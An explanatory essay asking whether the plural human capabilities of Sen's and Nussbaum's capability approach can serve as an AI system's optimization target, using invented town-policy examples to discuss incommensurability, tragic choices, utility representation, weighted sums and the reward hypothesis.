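# Can a Plural Set of Human Capabilities Be an AI System's Optimization Target?

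## What would it mean for an AI system to aim at people's capabilities?

The capability approach is a framework in economics and political philosophy for judging how people fare, and how just their society is, by what they are really able to do and be. The economist Amartya Sen began to develop it around 1980, and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum later built a theory of justice on it. Robeyns and Byskov (2025), in *The Capability Approach* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy), trace it to two claims: that the freedom to achieve well-being is of primary moral importance, and that well-being consists in people's capabilities and functionings. Its users look at several dimensions of a life at once, such as health, education and a say in politics.

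An AI system that optimizes normally needs a single ranking of the outcomes it could bring about, and designers nearly always supply that ranking by giving each outcome a number. People's capabilities form a standard with many parts, so anyone who wants an AI system to serve them has to decide whether that standard can serve the same purpose as a single number or should enter the system in some other way.

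Sen developed the approach in opposition to two established ways of measuring how well people's lives are going. The philosopher John Rawls had tied social justice to material resources, liberties and opportunities, and Sen replied that a disabled person needs more and different resources than an able-bodied one. Utilitarians looked to satisfaction or fulfilled preferences. According to the philosopher Ingrid Robeyns, Sen objected that this would oblige us to say that a contented slave leads a good life. Income is not a safe substitute either. In *Development as Freedom*, Sen (2000) grants that wealth and the ability to live as we would like are connected, but he thinks the link may be weak and may depend heavily on other circumstances.

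### Functionings, capabilities and capability sets

A functioning is something a person actually does or is, such as being well nourished, voting, or reading a novel. It need not be active: in *Creating Capabilities*, Nussbaum (2011) counts lying peacefully in the grass as a functioning. A capability is a real opportunity to achieve a functioning, whether or not the person takes it.

Sen's best-known illustration compares a person who is fasting with one who is starving. Neither is eating, so their functioning is the same where nutrition is concerned, and a survey of calorie intake would not distinguish them. Their capabilities differ because only the person fasting could choose to eat. An official who relied only on the intake figures would see the same problem in both cases, and might force-feed someone who had chosen to fast.

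A capability set is all the combinations of functionings that a person could achieve. Nussbaum describes poor single mothers in the United States who must choose between a decent living standard and good care for their child, because some welfare rules require them to take full-time work even when no good child care is available. If we consider each opportunity separately, such a mother seems to have both, but her capability set contains no combination that includes both.

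London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, adapt Sen's notation for an audience of AI developers. Let *x* stand for the resources a person commands, *c* for her personal characteristics, *s* for the conditions of her society, and *f* for one way of using what she has. Then her functionings are

*b* = *f*(*x*; *s*, *c*)

where *b* is a list with one entry for each functioning. At the moment of choice she can pick *x* from the resources within her reach (call that range *X*) and *f* from the patterns of use open to her (call that range *F*). She cannot pick *c* or *s*. Her capability set *Q* is everything she could reach by varying what she can vary:

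*Q* = { *f*(*x*; *s*, *c*) : *x* in *X*, *f* in *F* }

One of their examples is an older woman who wants to read books of her own choosing. She needs to be able to read English, the physical ability and the means to get to a library, a society that has libraries, and no social norm that keeps her out of them. If the bus line closes or her legs weaken, *Q* shrinks, even if she has as much money as before. Writers on capabilities call *c* and *s* conversion factors because they govern how well a person can convert resources into functionings. *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (Ratti and Graves, 2025) uses an example from work on technology, in which a bicycle greatly expands what its owner can do in the Netherlands, where there are cycle paths, but does little for someone who lives in a desert.

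Theorists also disagree about what makes a capability set valuable. One tradition in economics values a set of options by the best use a person can make of it, so removing every option except the best one doesn't lower the set's value. Nussbaum rejects this because she holds that options are freedoms and that freedom has value in itself. The disagreement would matter a good deal for an AI system that was good at predicting people's choices, because on the economists' measure it could remove every option except the one each person would choose without lowering anyone's score.

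### Nussbaum's list and Sen's comparisons

Not every capability deserves protection. Nussbaum's example of a trivial one is the ability to whistle "Yankee Doodle Dandy" while standing on one's head, and some capacities, such as the capacity for cruelty, are bad. She selects by asking what a life worthy of human dignity requires, and arrives at ten central capabilities that a decent political order must secure for everyone:

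1. Life: living to the end of a life of normal length.
2. Bodily health, including nourishment and shelter.
3. Bodily integrity: moving about freely, safety from assault, choice in matters of reproduction.
4. Senses, imagination and thought, cultivated by an adequate education.
5. Emotions: being able to love, grieve and feel justified anger.
6. Practical reason: forming a conception of the good and planning one's own life.
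7. Affiliation: living with others, and having the social bases of self-respect.
8. Other species: living in relation to animals, plants and nature.
9. Play.
10. Control over one's environment, both political (taking part in political choices) and material (property and work).

She offers the list as a proposal that others may contest item by item. When someone asks why it includes play, she points to the many women who work for a wage and then do all the domestic labour, and who lose far more than rest as a result.

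Each item has a threshold, a minimum level that society owes each person. Nussbaum leaves it to each nation to set the exact level through its own political process, and she denies that a surplus of one central capability can make up for a shortfall in another. The threshold applies to *combined* capabilities, which are people's internal capabilities (the skills and traits they have developed, such as literacy or self-confidence) together with the political, social and economic conditions in which they can use them. A state that educates its citizens to speak on politics but represses speech has given them the internal capability without the combined one. Likewise, a tutoring program may teach a girl to argue a case, but whether she can then speak at a public meeting depends on things that no tutoring program controls.

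The goal is also capability, not functioning, at least for adults. Nussbaum sees a "huge moral difference" between promoting health and promoting the capability to be healthy, because only the second respects a person's choice of how to live. The philosopher Richard Arneson disagrees and would let government push people into healthy habits. Nussbaum does make exceptions. She accepts compulsory schooling, because children need it to have adult capabilities later, and she would not let government offer people the option of humiliation.

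Sen mainly wants to establish capability as the right thing to look at when we compare the quality of lives across countries or policies, and he uses neither a fixed list nor a threshold. Nussbaum wants an account of minimum justice and deliberately doesn't give a full assessment of how well a society is doing. The division into these two branches is Nussbaum's own, and Robeyns (2016), in *Capabilitarianism*, finds it too narrow because it leaves out, among other things, work on what efficiency means in capability terms, the evaluation of small projects, and the design of technology. The contrast between Sen and Nussbaum is still useful for designing an optimizing system. Comparing lives involves judging which of two situations is better, which is close to what an optimizer requires. A minimum is used to check whether anybody has fallen below it, so it may provide no way to rank two situations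 in which nobody has.

### Objectives, rewards and optimizers

An AI system aims at something in the sense that its designers have chosen an objective, a quantity to make as large or as small as possible. An optimizer is the procedure that searches for whatever achieves this. It may search over a neural network's internal settings during training, or over possible actions when a finished system makes a plan. A reward is a number that scores one step of behaviour, and when rewards are used, the objective is usually their sum over time. Suppose a delivery robot gets 10 points for handing over a parcel and loses 1 point for each minute on the road. A six-minute route earns 4 points and a nine-minute route earns 1, so the optimizer picks the shorter one. The search does not depend on what the points stand for. Because each total is a single number, the optimizer can always compare two routes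 and find that one scores higher or that they tie.

Chatbot developers seldom write such numbers by hand. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, developers fit a reward function to the comparisons, and training then pushes the chatbot towards answers that the function scores highly. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that this method assumes a single scale lies behind people's choices. The usual model makes the probability of choosing option *c* proportional to exp(*β* × *U*(*c*)), where *U* is the person's utility (one number for how good the option is to her) and *β* sets how reliably she picks the better option. At *β* = 0 she chooses at random. At *β* = 1, she chooses an option one unit better than its only alternative about 73% of the time. The formula cannot represent a person who finds two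 options impossible to compare, and would treat her hesitation as a sign that they are nearly equal in utility.

This practice has led some researchers to look beyond preferences as the target of alignment, the effort to make AI systems act reliably in accordance with human values. (The term is disputed. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) lists the mere reliable execution of users' tasks as one of the term's meanings.) According to IEAI (2026), an institute for AI ethics at the Technical University of Munich, most widely used systems rest on the assumption that behaviour in line with people's preferences will also be in line with their values. Research papers often share this assumption. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, a review of 94 papers, found that most never define values and use preferences as a stand-in. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman,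 Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) object that preferences mix values with impulse, addiction and social pressure. A person who puts career before relationships leaves the same record whether she is ambitious or under pressure from others. Sen uses the contented slave to make a related point, that people can come to want little because little is on offer. *Positive Alignment* (2026) proposes human flourishing as a replacement for preferences, while Edelman and colleagues want "thick" models that record why people value things, though they admit that these are still mostly theoretical. Capabilities are another candidate, but somebody has to say which ones count, a problem that preferences seem to avoid. Edelman and colleagues would answer that preferences don't avoid it, because any attempt to clean them up, for instance by discounting choices made under addiction, already draws on a view of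 what is good for people.

### A score, a limit or a standard

An AI system might aim at people's capabilities by maximizing a score that measures them. The most developed recent proposal of this kind is Heitzig and Potham's *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026). For every goal a person might have, their system would estimate how likely she is to attain it, with a discount for delay. It would then combine these estimates into one figure for her power. Someone who can bring about any one of eight goals with certainty has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of power. The system would combine these figures across people, giving the most weight to those with the least power, and then across time. It tends to choose actions that raise the total. Heitzig and Potham take their inspiration from Sen and do not use a list of capabilities like Nussbaum's, which they consider difficult to compile.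 The drawback is that every goal in the set counts equally, so a trivial goal such as whistling upside down would count as much as voting if both were included. They derive the score mathematically and apply it to stylized situations, leaving empirical tests to a companion paper.

Capabilities might instead set limits on action while the system pursues some other objective. London and Heidari describe a limit of this kind. They imagine rating a person's access to each of the ten central capabilities, with a threshold for each, and count an interaction as permissible only if it leaves her at least one way of living that meets every threshold. The limit applies to what she could do, so she remains free to fast, or to work longer hours than anyone requires. They acknowledge that the condition is weak, since an interaction might remove most of her options and still satisfy it, so they also require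 respect for her own life plan. They intend their model to give ethicists and engineers a common vocabulary, not to automate compliance.

That intention comes closer to treating capabilities as a standard by which people judge the system. Ratti and Graves take this approach to medical AI. A hospital tool's only objective might be to predict the course of an illness accurately. People who audit it would ask which central capabilities it affects, and whether the conversion factors are in place for patients to benefit. No one has to combine ten capabilities into one number, because nothing is maximizing them. But the audit doesn't change the tool's objective, and any problem the auditors miss goes uncorrected.

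### Four policies for one town

An invented case lets us compare these options on the same figures. A town uses an AI system to assess four policies, A, B, C and D. The system scores each policy from 0 to 100 on health, schooling and political voice, and the town has set a minimum of 40 on each.

| Policy | Health | Schooling | Political voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 60 | 45 |
| B | 95 | 80 | 20 |
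| C | 60 | 55 | 44 |
| D | 50 | 50 | 60 |
| Minimum | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The numbers are made up, and the three dimensions correspond only loosely to three of Nussbaum's ten capabilities. Someone has already chosen to leave others, such as play and affiliation, out of the table.

Each column also depends on a judgement about scale. Suppose the health score comes from life expectancy, with 0 at 40 years and 100 at 90 years. A life expectancy of 75 years then scores 70, as under policy A. If the designers put 0 at 20 years and 100 at 85, the same 75 years scores about 85. The minimum score of 40 would also correspond to 46 years instead of 60. No medical finding determines which end points are right.

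The other columns also require a choice about what to count. Schooling could mean years of attendance or test results, and the choice has consequences outside the table. Edelman and colleagues describe how a focus on standardized test scores narrows the options that voters and parents consider, until policy debate is about raising scores and nobody proposes educating creative or well-rounded citizens. Political voice could mean election turnout, which is a functioning, or the real opportunity to vote and speak at meetings, which is a capability and harder to observe. A town-wide figure can also hide differences between people. An average schooling score of 60 could describe a town where every child is at 60, or one where half are at 90 and the other half are at 30, below the minimum.

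## Are the central capabilities incommensurable, and does that rule out trade-offs?

Policy B would give the invented town the best health and schooling in the table but leave political voice at 20, half the minimum. On a plain average of the three columns, B ranks first with 65, ahead of A with 58. Nussbaum would object to averaging them because she holds that the central capabilities differ in quality as well as quantity, so no single numerical scale can represent them without distortion. She also holds that neither a surplus of one capability nor a gift of money can make up for a shortfall in another.

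Nussbaum's example is a citizen whose government violates his constitutional right to religious freedom. He has a claim against the government even if he is comfortable, well fed and secure in every other respect. In *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, Nussbaum (2003) argues more generally that, as a matter of justice, a society that neglects one central capability to promote the others has "shortchanged its citizens".

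Part of this is practical. Each capability needs its own kind of provision, and a clinic doesn't teach anyone to read. An economist can accept that and still value the results on one scale, just as a shop puts prices on bread and bricks. The moral part is harder to reconcile with a single scale. If the state owes a person one thing, giving them plenty of something else doesn't meet that obligation. This argument applies only up to the minimum, because Nussbaum makes no commitment about how to handle inequalities above it. It therefore doesn't rule out the town choosing between A and D, which both meet every minimum, by giving up some health for some political voice.

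### The obvious question and the tragic question

Nussbaum's main example of a conflict between capabilities comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where poor parents may feel they have to keep their children out of school because the family needs the children's wages to survive. Nussbaum thinks that when two capabilities on her list conflict like this, "any course we select involves doing wrong to someone," whereas an economist would naturally ask how to make the trade-off.

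Nussbaum (2000), in *The Costs of Tragedy*, separates two questions that such a case raises. The obvious question is what to do. The tragic question is whether any available option is free from serious moral wrongdoing. Cost-benefit analysis, which totals the gains and losses of each option, usually in money, helps with the obvious question. In her view it doesn't help with asking or answering the tragic one, and it often hides the tragedy by making the obvious question look like the only one.

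Nussbaum uses motorcyclists and voters to argue that the analysis can't account for a wrong by counting it as a very large cost. A motorcyclist who hates a helmet law may be willing to pay a good deal to ride without a helmet. Many citizens would pay little for the right to vote, and some would want to be paid for voting. An analysis that measures losses by willingness to pay could therefore rate the helmet law as the greater loss, though only the loss of the vote violates justice. She doesn't treat every lost freedom as a wrong, and would happily limit the freedom of the rich to make large campaign donations and of industry to pollute.

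So whether a conflict counts as tragic depends on what is on the list and where the nation has set each threshold. Nussbaum admits that if a nation sets them too high, tragic conflicts will turn up everywhere. Setting them too low is easier to overlook, and an official who dislikes the answer to the tragic question can change it by moving a threshold. For example, if the town lowers its minimum for political voice from 40 to 20, policy B no longer leaves anyone below a minimum, although nobody's life has changed.

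### School meals in Tamil Nadu and Kerala

Nussbaum argues that the tragic question is useful because it sends people looking for ways to avoid such choices in future. Her best example is the Indian state of Kerala, which introduced flexible school hours and a nutritious midday meal that more than made up for the children's lost wages. Her *Aspiration and the Capabilities List* (2015) corrects this account, crediting Tamil Nadu with pioneering the meal, which Kerala then adopted. In orders that began in 2001, India's Supreme Court made the meal mandatory in all government schools and set guidelines for its calorie and protein content.

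The school meals changed the choice parents faced, because a child could now eat by going to school. The family's capability set gained a combination it had lacked, schooling together with food. An analyst who asked only how much schooling was worth how much food would have found a rate of exchange but left parents with the same choice.

The evidence for the size of the effect is thin. Nussbaum wrote in 2011 that the program "virtually wiped out illiteracy" in Kerala, but she doesn't separate the effect of the meal from that of the flexible hours, and in 2015 she also mentioned that the successful states had kept corruption down. However, her argument requires only that a relatively poor state found an affordable way around a conflict that had looked unavoidable.

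When there are two ways of promoting one capability, Nussbaum advises choosing the one that also promotes others. This rule doesn't need weights if the chosen option does no harm elsewhere, because it then dominates the alternative. She also borrows the idea of a "fertile functioning", one that tends to bring others with it, from the philosophers Jonathan Wolff and Avner De-Shalit. For example, Vasanti, the Gujarati woman whose story runs through *Creating Capabilities*, got a loan that let her stay away from an abusive husband, find work and take part in politics. A government short of money can therefore put credit first without treating it as more important than bodily integrity.

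Attacking one problem at a time can create others. *Aspiration and the Capabilities List* recounts an experiment by the psychologist Dietrich Dörner in which well-meaning people tried to improve a simulated developing society. They typically attacked one major problem, such as malaria, without considering how insecticide would affect farming or how a sudden drop in mortality would affect population and resources. Within a few simulated generations, the society was worse off than when they started.

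### The economist's reply

The money for the school meals could have gone to clinics or roads. An economist will say that every budget implies trade-offs, whether or not anyone writes them down. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis*, Kelman, a critic of the method, reports its usual defence, which is that the alternative to systematic thinking about consequences would seem to be unexamined decision-making.

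An example with invented figures shows the strength of this reply. One town office spends a grant on a clinic that adds 5 points of health, though the same money would have added 8 points of schooling. Another spends an equal grant on evening classes that add 4 points of schooling, though the money would have added 6 points of health. Together they add 5 points of health and 4 of schooling. If each had done the opposite, the town would have gained 6 points of health and 8 of schooling for the same money. The offices were using different implicit rates between health and schooling. With hundreds of offices, the simplest way to avoid such waste is for all of them to use the same rate.

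Nussbaum has no reason to defend the waste, and she accepts more of the economist's case than her language suggests. She agrees that governments may have to set priorities for a time, and she wants them to move people closer to a threshold they can't yet reach, for instance by equalizing access to primary school before they can offer everyone secondary school. But she would not conclude from the town's choice of health over schooling that the extra health made up for the missing schooling. A rate worked out from a budget describes what the town did with the money it had, not whether the children who went without got what they were owed. If they didn't, that is a reason to question the budget.

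Nussbaum took a stricter position on trade-offs in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), ruling them out among the central capabilities up to the threshold. If a society can't give some people all ten capabilities, she holds that it must give them as many as possible, as fully as possible. Stein (2009), in *Nussbaum: A Utilitarian Critique*, objects that she has no principle for deciding between the shortfalls that remain.

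### Scale, compensation and ranking

Some of this dispute comes from the word "incommensurable". According to Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, philosophers have used it for a "jumble of loosely related ideas" about things that lack a common measure. Three of these ideas matter for capabilities. Two values may have no common scale, so nobody can say how many units of one equal a unit of the other. It may be impossible for a gain in one value to make up for a loss in the other. Or two options may be impossible to rank, because neither is better and they are not equally good. People often assume these ideas go together, but each can be true without the others.

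Options can be ranked even when their values have no common scale. Policy A scores higher than C in every column, so A is better, and we don't have to decide how many points of schooling a point of health is worth. Some philosophers use "incommensurable" for this kind of case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, they would say that oatmeal may be clearly better than cereal for breakfast even though it is impossible to say by how much.

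A loss can also go uncompensated when both options can be measured on the same scale. In *Sophie's Choice*, a guard at a Nazi camp forces a mother to choose which of her two children will live, and both will die if she refuses. A child's life is at stake on each side, and the two outcomes may be equally bad, but one child's survival doesn't make up for the other's death. The philosopher James Griffin calls this irreplaceability and warns that people easily mistake it for incomparability.

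Griffin also describes trumping, where any amount of one value, however small, is worth more than any amount of another. Trumping rules out compensation, even though both values may be measurable on the same scale. Stein similarly argues that Nussbaum presents her view as a denial of commensurability but is really committed to commensurability across the threshold. He has a point, since anyone who puts all shortfalls ahead of all surpluses has already compared them. Nussbaum could concede this and still claim that no surplus makes up for a shortfall.

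Having several values doesn't by itself make options impossible to rank, and options might be impossible to rank even with a single value. Ruth Chang suggests that if pleasure has both quantity and quality, as John Stuart Mill thought, two pleasures might not be comparable. Nussbaum asserts that the central capabilities have no common scale and that one capability doesn't compensate for a shortfall below the threshold in another. She says much less about ranking, and on that she differs from Sen.

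### The small-improvement test

It is hard to tell two options that can't be ranked from two that are nearly equal, since people hesitate over both. Philosophers test for the difference by slightly improving one option, and the best-known example is Joseph Raz's. A person could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and neither seems better. If the two careers were exactly equal, a slightly improved legal career, say with a little more pay, would have to be better than the musical one. To most people it doesn't seem to be, so the original two weren't equal.

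The same steps apply to policies A and D in the town. A has more health and schooling, and D has more political voice.

1. The residents judge that neither A nor D is better overall.
2. Let D+ be the same as D with one more point of health (51 instead of 50). D+ is better than D.
3. If A and D were equally good, D+ would also be better than A.
4. The residents judge that D+ is not better than A.
5. So, if the residents are right, A is not better than D, not worse, and not equally good.

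The word "overall" is important here, because the residents would have no trouble ranking the two policies on political voice alone.

No pair of numbers can behave like this. Either one is larger or they are equal, and if they are equal, any increase to one breaks the tie. A system that gives each policy a single score would therefore have to rank A above D, below it or exactly equal to it, and if they were equal, one extra point of health would change the ranking. The same test applies to the usual model behind chatbot training, which treats hesitation as a near tie and so predicts that a noticeable improvement to one option will shift people's choices towards it. If people stay evenly split after an improvement that they clearly notice and want, a near tie is probably the wrong explanation.

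The test relies on taking the residents' judgements at face value, and several philosophers don't. Some think that one option is better, or that the two are equal, and that we don't know which. John Broome and others blame vagueness. Just as there are borderline cases of baldness, it may be neither true nor false that D is at least as good as A. Chang accepts that the three usual relations fail but thinks that a fourth, being "on a par", can hold instead. She argues for this by comparing the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. She imagines a series of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo, each slightly less creative than the one before, and ends with someone clearly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with the last sculptor, and one small step up the series shouldn't make comparison impossible, so he is comparable with all of them, including Michelangelo.

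Which explanation is right matters to the designer of a scoring system. If the trouble is ignorance, there may be a correct score that the system hasn't found. If it is vagueness, there may be a range of acceptable weights, with no fact that makes one of them the right one. If the options are on a par, or if no comparison holds between them at all, any pair of scores will misstate how they relate. The test shows that it is wrong to treat A and D as exactly tied, but it doesn't by itself show which of these explanations is right.

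### Sen, Nussbaum and Eteocles

According to Nussbaum, Sen thinks tragic cases expose a defect in standard economics, which typically demands a complete ordering, one that ranks every pair of possible states of affairs. He insists that in a tragic case we can't rank one alternative above the other, so any good ordering will be incomplete. Nussbaum thinks he is probably right that the demand for completeness is misguided, but she holds that in some tragic cases we can rank one alternative above the other.

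Her counterexample is Eteocles, who defends Thebes against an army led by his own brother in Aeschylus' play *Seven against Thebes*. Choosing to kill his brother was a horrible wrong, but the alternative, the destruction of the entire city, was clearly worse. So the options could be ranked, even though every one of them involved doing wrong.

The Greek king's choice may be of limited use for understanding capabilities, because lives are at stake on both sides and many more on one, which makes the ranking unusually easy. The example of the parents in Gujarat would support Nussbaum's distinction without relying on numbers. Food and schooling are different goods, yet a parent who keeps a child at work so that the family can survive may have no doubt about which outcome is worse. The child has still lost an education that she was owed.

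Other cases fit Sen's description better. A pupil of Jean-Paul Sartre was torn between joining the Free French Forces in England and staying at home to help his mother live. Different values favoured the two options, and it is not obvious that either was better. Sen needs only some cases like this to reject the demand for a complete ordering. Nussbaum's point is that the options in a tragic choice can sometimes be ranked, and the case of Eteocles is enough to show that. The two contradict each other only if Sen holds that every tragic case is unrankable, and Nussbaum says he is mistaken if he holds this. Sen also thinks people can choose well with an incomplete ranking, since a choice can be justified when no available option is better.

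### The wrong that a score leaves out

Nussbaum's side of this dispute is easier to reconcile with an optimizer, because she allows a ranking in many conflicts and a score can express a ranking. But she also thinks the ranking leaves something out. Suppose A, C and D all fall through, and the town has to choose between B and a new policy E, which would leave health at 15, schooling at 20 and political voice at 30. Most people would call E worse. A system that averages the columns gives B 65 and E about 22, so it picks B, and Nussbaum may well agree. The same system would pick A over C and report the result in the same way, as the higher of two scores. But A and C are both acceptable policies, whereas B and E would each fail some of the town's residents.

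A designer might try to account for the wrong in the score by subtracting 50 points from any policy that leaves a minimum unmet. B then scores 15 and E about −28. The gap is still about 43 points, because every available option receives the same penalty. Making the penalty larger for deeper shortfalls would change the gap, but the system would still just return the better of the two. The penalty affects the choice only if some option avoids it or incurs less of it, and in a tragic case no option avoids it.

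The designer can add a separate warning for when no policy on the list meets every minimum, which is easy to compute from the table. The town would then have to decide how to respond, and for Nussbaum the right response is to look for a policy like the school meals that isn't on the list yet.

A system that could propose policies as well as rank them might find such a policy by itself, depending on the score it was given to maximize. Imagine a poor family whose child works, with 60 points for food and 20 for schooling, and a minimum of 40 on each. School meals would keep food at 60 and raise schooling to 55, for an average of 57.5. Suppose food parcels bought with the same money would raise food to 100 but leave schooling at 20, for an average of 60. A system that maximizes the average would send the parcels, and the child would stay out of school.

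## When can several goods be represented by one number?

The system chose food parcels over school meals only because it maximized an average. If it had maximized the lower of the family's two figures, school meals would have won by 55 to 20, and the child would have gone to school. Both rules give each option a single number, so an objection to one score is not always an objection to scoring. Which rankings can be represented by some score is a separate question from which can be represented by a simple score such as an average.

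### Completeness, transitivity and continuity

Economists say that a ranking has a utility function if we can give each option a number so that better options get higher numbers and tied options get equal ones. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, describe a ranking as a person's answers to a questionnaire about every pair of options. The answers don't show how strongly she prefers one option to another, so the sizes of the numbers mean nothing yet. Scores of 1, 2 and 3 express the same ranking as 1, 50 and 51.

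The economist Gerard Debreu proved in the 1950s that a ranking of bundles of goods has a utility function if the ranking is complete, transitive and continuous.

Sen rejected completeness, the requirement that every pair of options be ranked or tied. The residents' verdict on A and D violates it. Ranking options by a score always satisfies it, so Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, concludes that AI agents built as optimizers cannot recognize such cases.

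Transitivity requires that if X is at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z. A sensible-looking rule for comparing several goods can violate this. Suppose the town prefers whichever policy does better on more of the goods. Policy P scores 80 for health, 60 for schooling and 40 for political voice. Q scores 40, 80 and 60, and R scores 60, 40 and 80. Q beats P on schooling and voice, R beats Q on health and voice, and P beats R on health and schooling. No single score can represent these preferences, because it would have to be higher for Q than for P, higher for R than for Q, and higher for P than for R. A system that followed the rule could switch from P to Q to R and back to P for ever, and each switch would be an improvement according to the rule.

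Continuity requires that if X is better than Y, anything close enough to X is better than anything close enough to Y. Strict priority violates this. Suppose political voice comes first and health only breaks ties. With voice at 20 in both cases, health of 90 is better than health of 10. But if voice in the case with health of 10 rises by any amount, however small, that case becomes the better one.

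This condition is easy to forget. *Where Utility Functions Do Not Exist* (Varma, 1989) points out that a finance textbook by Fama and Miller wrongly claimed that completeness and transitivity were enough for a utility function to exist.

Continuity is sufficient but not necessary for one number to represent a ranking. Mandler (2020), in *The lexicographic method in preference theory*, states the exact requirement for a complete and transitive ranking. There must be a set of benchmark options that can be numbered one, two, three and so on, such that whenever X ranks above Y, some benchmark falls between them or ties with one of them. A ranking with a threshold can meet this requirement. For instance, the town could rank policies by how many of the three minimums they meet. This ranking isn't continuous, because it jumps when political voice goes from 39.9 to 40, but the count itself represents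 it, with a score of 3 for A, C and D and 2 for B.

### Strict priority

Strict priority between two goods on continuous scales fails even this weaker requirement. Dean's lecture notes *Utility Maximization 2* give a short proof, which goes as follows when voice has priority over health.

1. Suppose a score exists. Take any level of voice, say 20. The score for voice 20 and health 2 must be higher than the score for voice 20 and health 1, so there is a gap between these two numbers.
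2. Every other level of voice has a gap of its own, for the same reason.
3. The gaps never overlap. Voice 21 with health 1 is better than voice 20 with health 2, so the whole gap for 21 lies above the whole gap for 20, and likewise for any two levels.
4. Every gap contains at least one fraction, a ratio of two whole numbers. So each level of voice could have a fraction to itself.
5. But a continuous scale has more levels than there are fractions. The fractions can be numbered one, two, three and so on, and the points on a continuous scale cannot. So the score does not exist.

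The proof relies on the scale being continuous, and the town's is not. If both columns contain only whole numbers from 0 to 100, the formula

score = 101 × voice + health

reproduces strict priority exactly. One extra point of voice adds 101, and health can never add more than 100. Voice 21 with health 0 scores 2,121, just above voice 20 with health 100, at 2,120. Applied to the four policies, the formula gives D 6,110, A 4,615, C 4,504 and B 2,115, which is their order on voice.

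The formula fails if the town starts to record tenths of a point. Voice 20.1 with health 0 then scores 2,030.1, less than the 2,070 for voice 20 with health 50. Raising the multiplier to 1,001 fixes this until the town records hundredths. Dean also proves that every complete and transitive ranking can be represented by a score if the options can be numbered one by one. A computer distinguishes only finitely many values, so any such ranking on a real machine has a score. The impossibility result is therefore a weak objection to an engineer who wants one number.

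A system can add up health and political voice in a single number and still refuse to give up a little voice for a lot of health. The system with the 101 formula would never make that trade, and it would let health fall from 100 to 0 for one more point of voice. Someone who objects to trade-offs should therefore check the formula before objecting to the use of a single number.

The formula trades the two goods off once outcomes are uncertain. Systems that plan under uncertainty usually maximize the expected score, which multiplies each possible score by its probability and adds up the results. A certain gain of one point of health is worth 1, while a 0.5% chance of one more point of voice is worth 0.505, so the system chooses health. It switches to voice once the chance exceeds 1 in 101. An official who gave voice strict priority would choose any chance of more voice, however small. So a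 formula that matches a person's ranking of certain outcomes may not match their ranking of risky ones.

### Weighted sums

The 101 formula is an extreme case of a weighted sum, in which the designer multiplies each column by a weight and adds the results. Weighted sums are the most common form of scalarization, which means turning several objectives into one number. A ranking must meet more than the three conditions to be represented by a weighted sum. First, how the town ranks levels of health must not depend on its political voice. A ranking by the lowest column breaks this rule, because raising health from 60 to 70 changes nothing if voice is at 20 but may improve the town's position if voice is at 90. Second, the trade-off rate between columns must be the same everywhere. If a point of voice is worth two points of health when the town has almost no political voice, it must also be worth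 two when the town has almost complete political voice.

The plain average that put B first is a weighted sum with equal weights. The table shows what happens as voice gets more weight and the other two columns share the rest equally.

| Weight on voice | A | B | C | D | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 58.3 | 65.0 | 53.0 | 53.3 | B |
| 0.48 | 55.4 | 55.1 | 51.0 | 54.8 | A |
| 0.60 | 53.0 | 47.0 | 49.4 | 56.0 | D |

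C never wins, and it shouldn't, because A dominates it. But A wins only if the weight on voice lies between about 0.474 and 0.5, which means a point of voice must be worth between 1.8 and 2 points of health or schooling. Below that range B wins, and above it D does. Many residents might think A the sensible choice, since it meets every minimum and has much better health than D, yet a designer would have to choose a weight within this narrow range to get it. The range also depends on the options. If A had scored one point less on both health and schooling, it would not have won at any weight on voice, as long as the other two weights stayed equal.

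Some options can't win under any weights. Imagine three options that score (0, 10), (4.5, 4.5) and (10, 0) on two goods. Let the weight on the left-hand good be *w* and the weight on the other be 1 − *w*. The scores are then

10 × (1 − *w*), 4.5 and 10 × *w*.

Either *w* or 1 − *w* is at least a half, so one of the lopsided options always scores at least 5, and the balanced option loses for any weights. Yet no option dominates it, and many people would choose it if the goods were, say, nourishment and schooling for a child.

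Someone who favours weighted sums can reply that tossing a coin between the lopsided options gives an average of 5 on each good, which is better than 4.5. That is a fair point if the goods add up over many tosses, as a company's profits do, but a poor one if each toss settles a child's life, because no child gets the average and each ends up with nothing of one good.

Other single scores do pick the balanced option, so the failure to pick it comes from adding the figures. Scoring each option by its lower figure gives the balanced option 4.5 and the others 0. Multiplying the two figures, which is the idea behind a geometric mean, gives it 20.25 and the others 0.

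### The reward hypothesis

In reinforcement learning, a system's objective is normally a sum of rewards over time. Richard Sutton proposed in 2004 that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximizing the expected sum of a single number that the system receives over time, an idea known as the reward hypothesis. In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton went further and argued that intelligence could be understood as serving to maximize reward.

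Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, replied that the argument fails if the reward has to be a single number. Silver and colleagues had written that such a reward "can represent weighted combinations of objectives" and had treated methods with several objectives as solutions to special cases. Vamplew and colleagues objected that weighted combinations miss some of the best compromises, such as the balanced option above, and cannot express strict priority. They also argued that a single reward is the special case, since a system that can handle any number of rewards can handle one.

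Their practical argument may be the better one. A system that has learned separately how its actions affect health, schooling and political voice can adapt at once if a new council cares more about voice. If it was trained only on the combined score, it has no record of how much each good contributed and would have to learn again.

Even with three separate columns, the system still needs a rule for choosing between a policy that scores (70, 60, 45) and one that scores (50, 50, 60). If that rule is complete and transitive, a single number can usually represent its ranking. The dispute is then whether that number can be a sum of rewards.

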